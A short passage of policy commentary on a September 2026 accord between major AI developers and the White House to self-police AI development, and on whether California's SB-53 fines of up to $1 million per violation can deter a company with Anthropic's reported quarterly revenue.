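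In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord does not appear to require independent directors, and no one can enforce it in court. The auditor may be its most useful part, depending on who hires the auditor and whether directors see the report before managers do.

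A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone will not deter a company of that size. It could even encourage vaguer policies, because a company can be fined for denying its board a veto only if its policy promised one.
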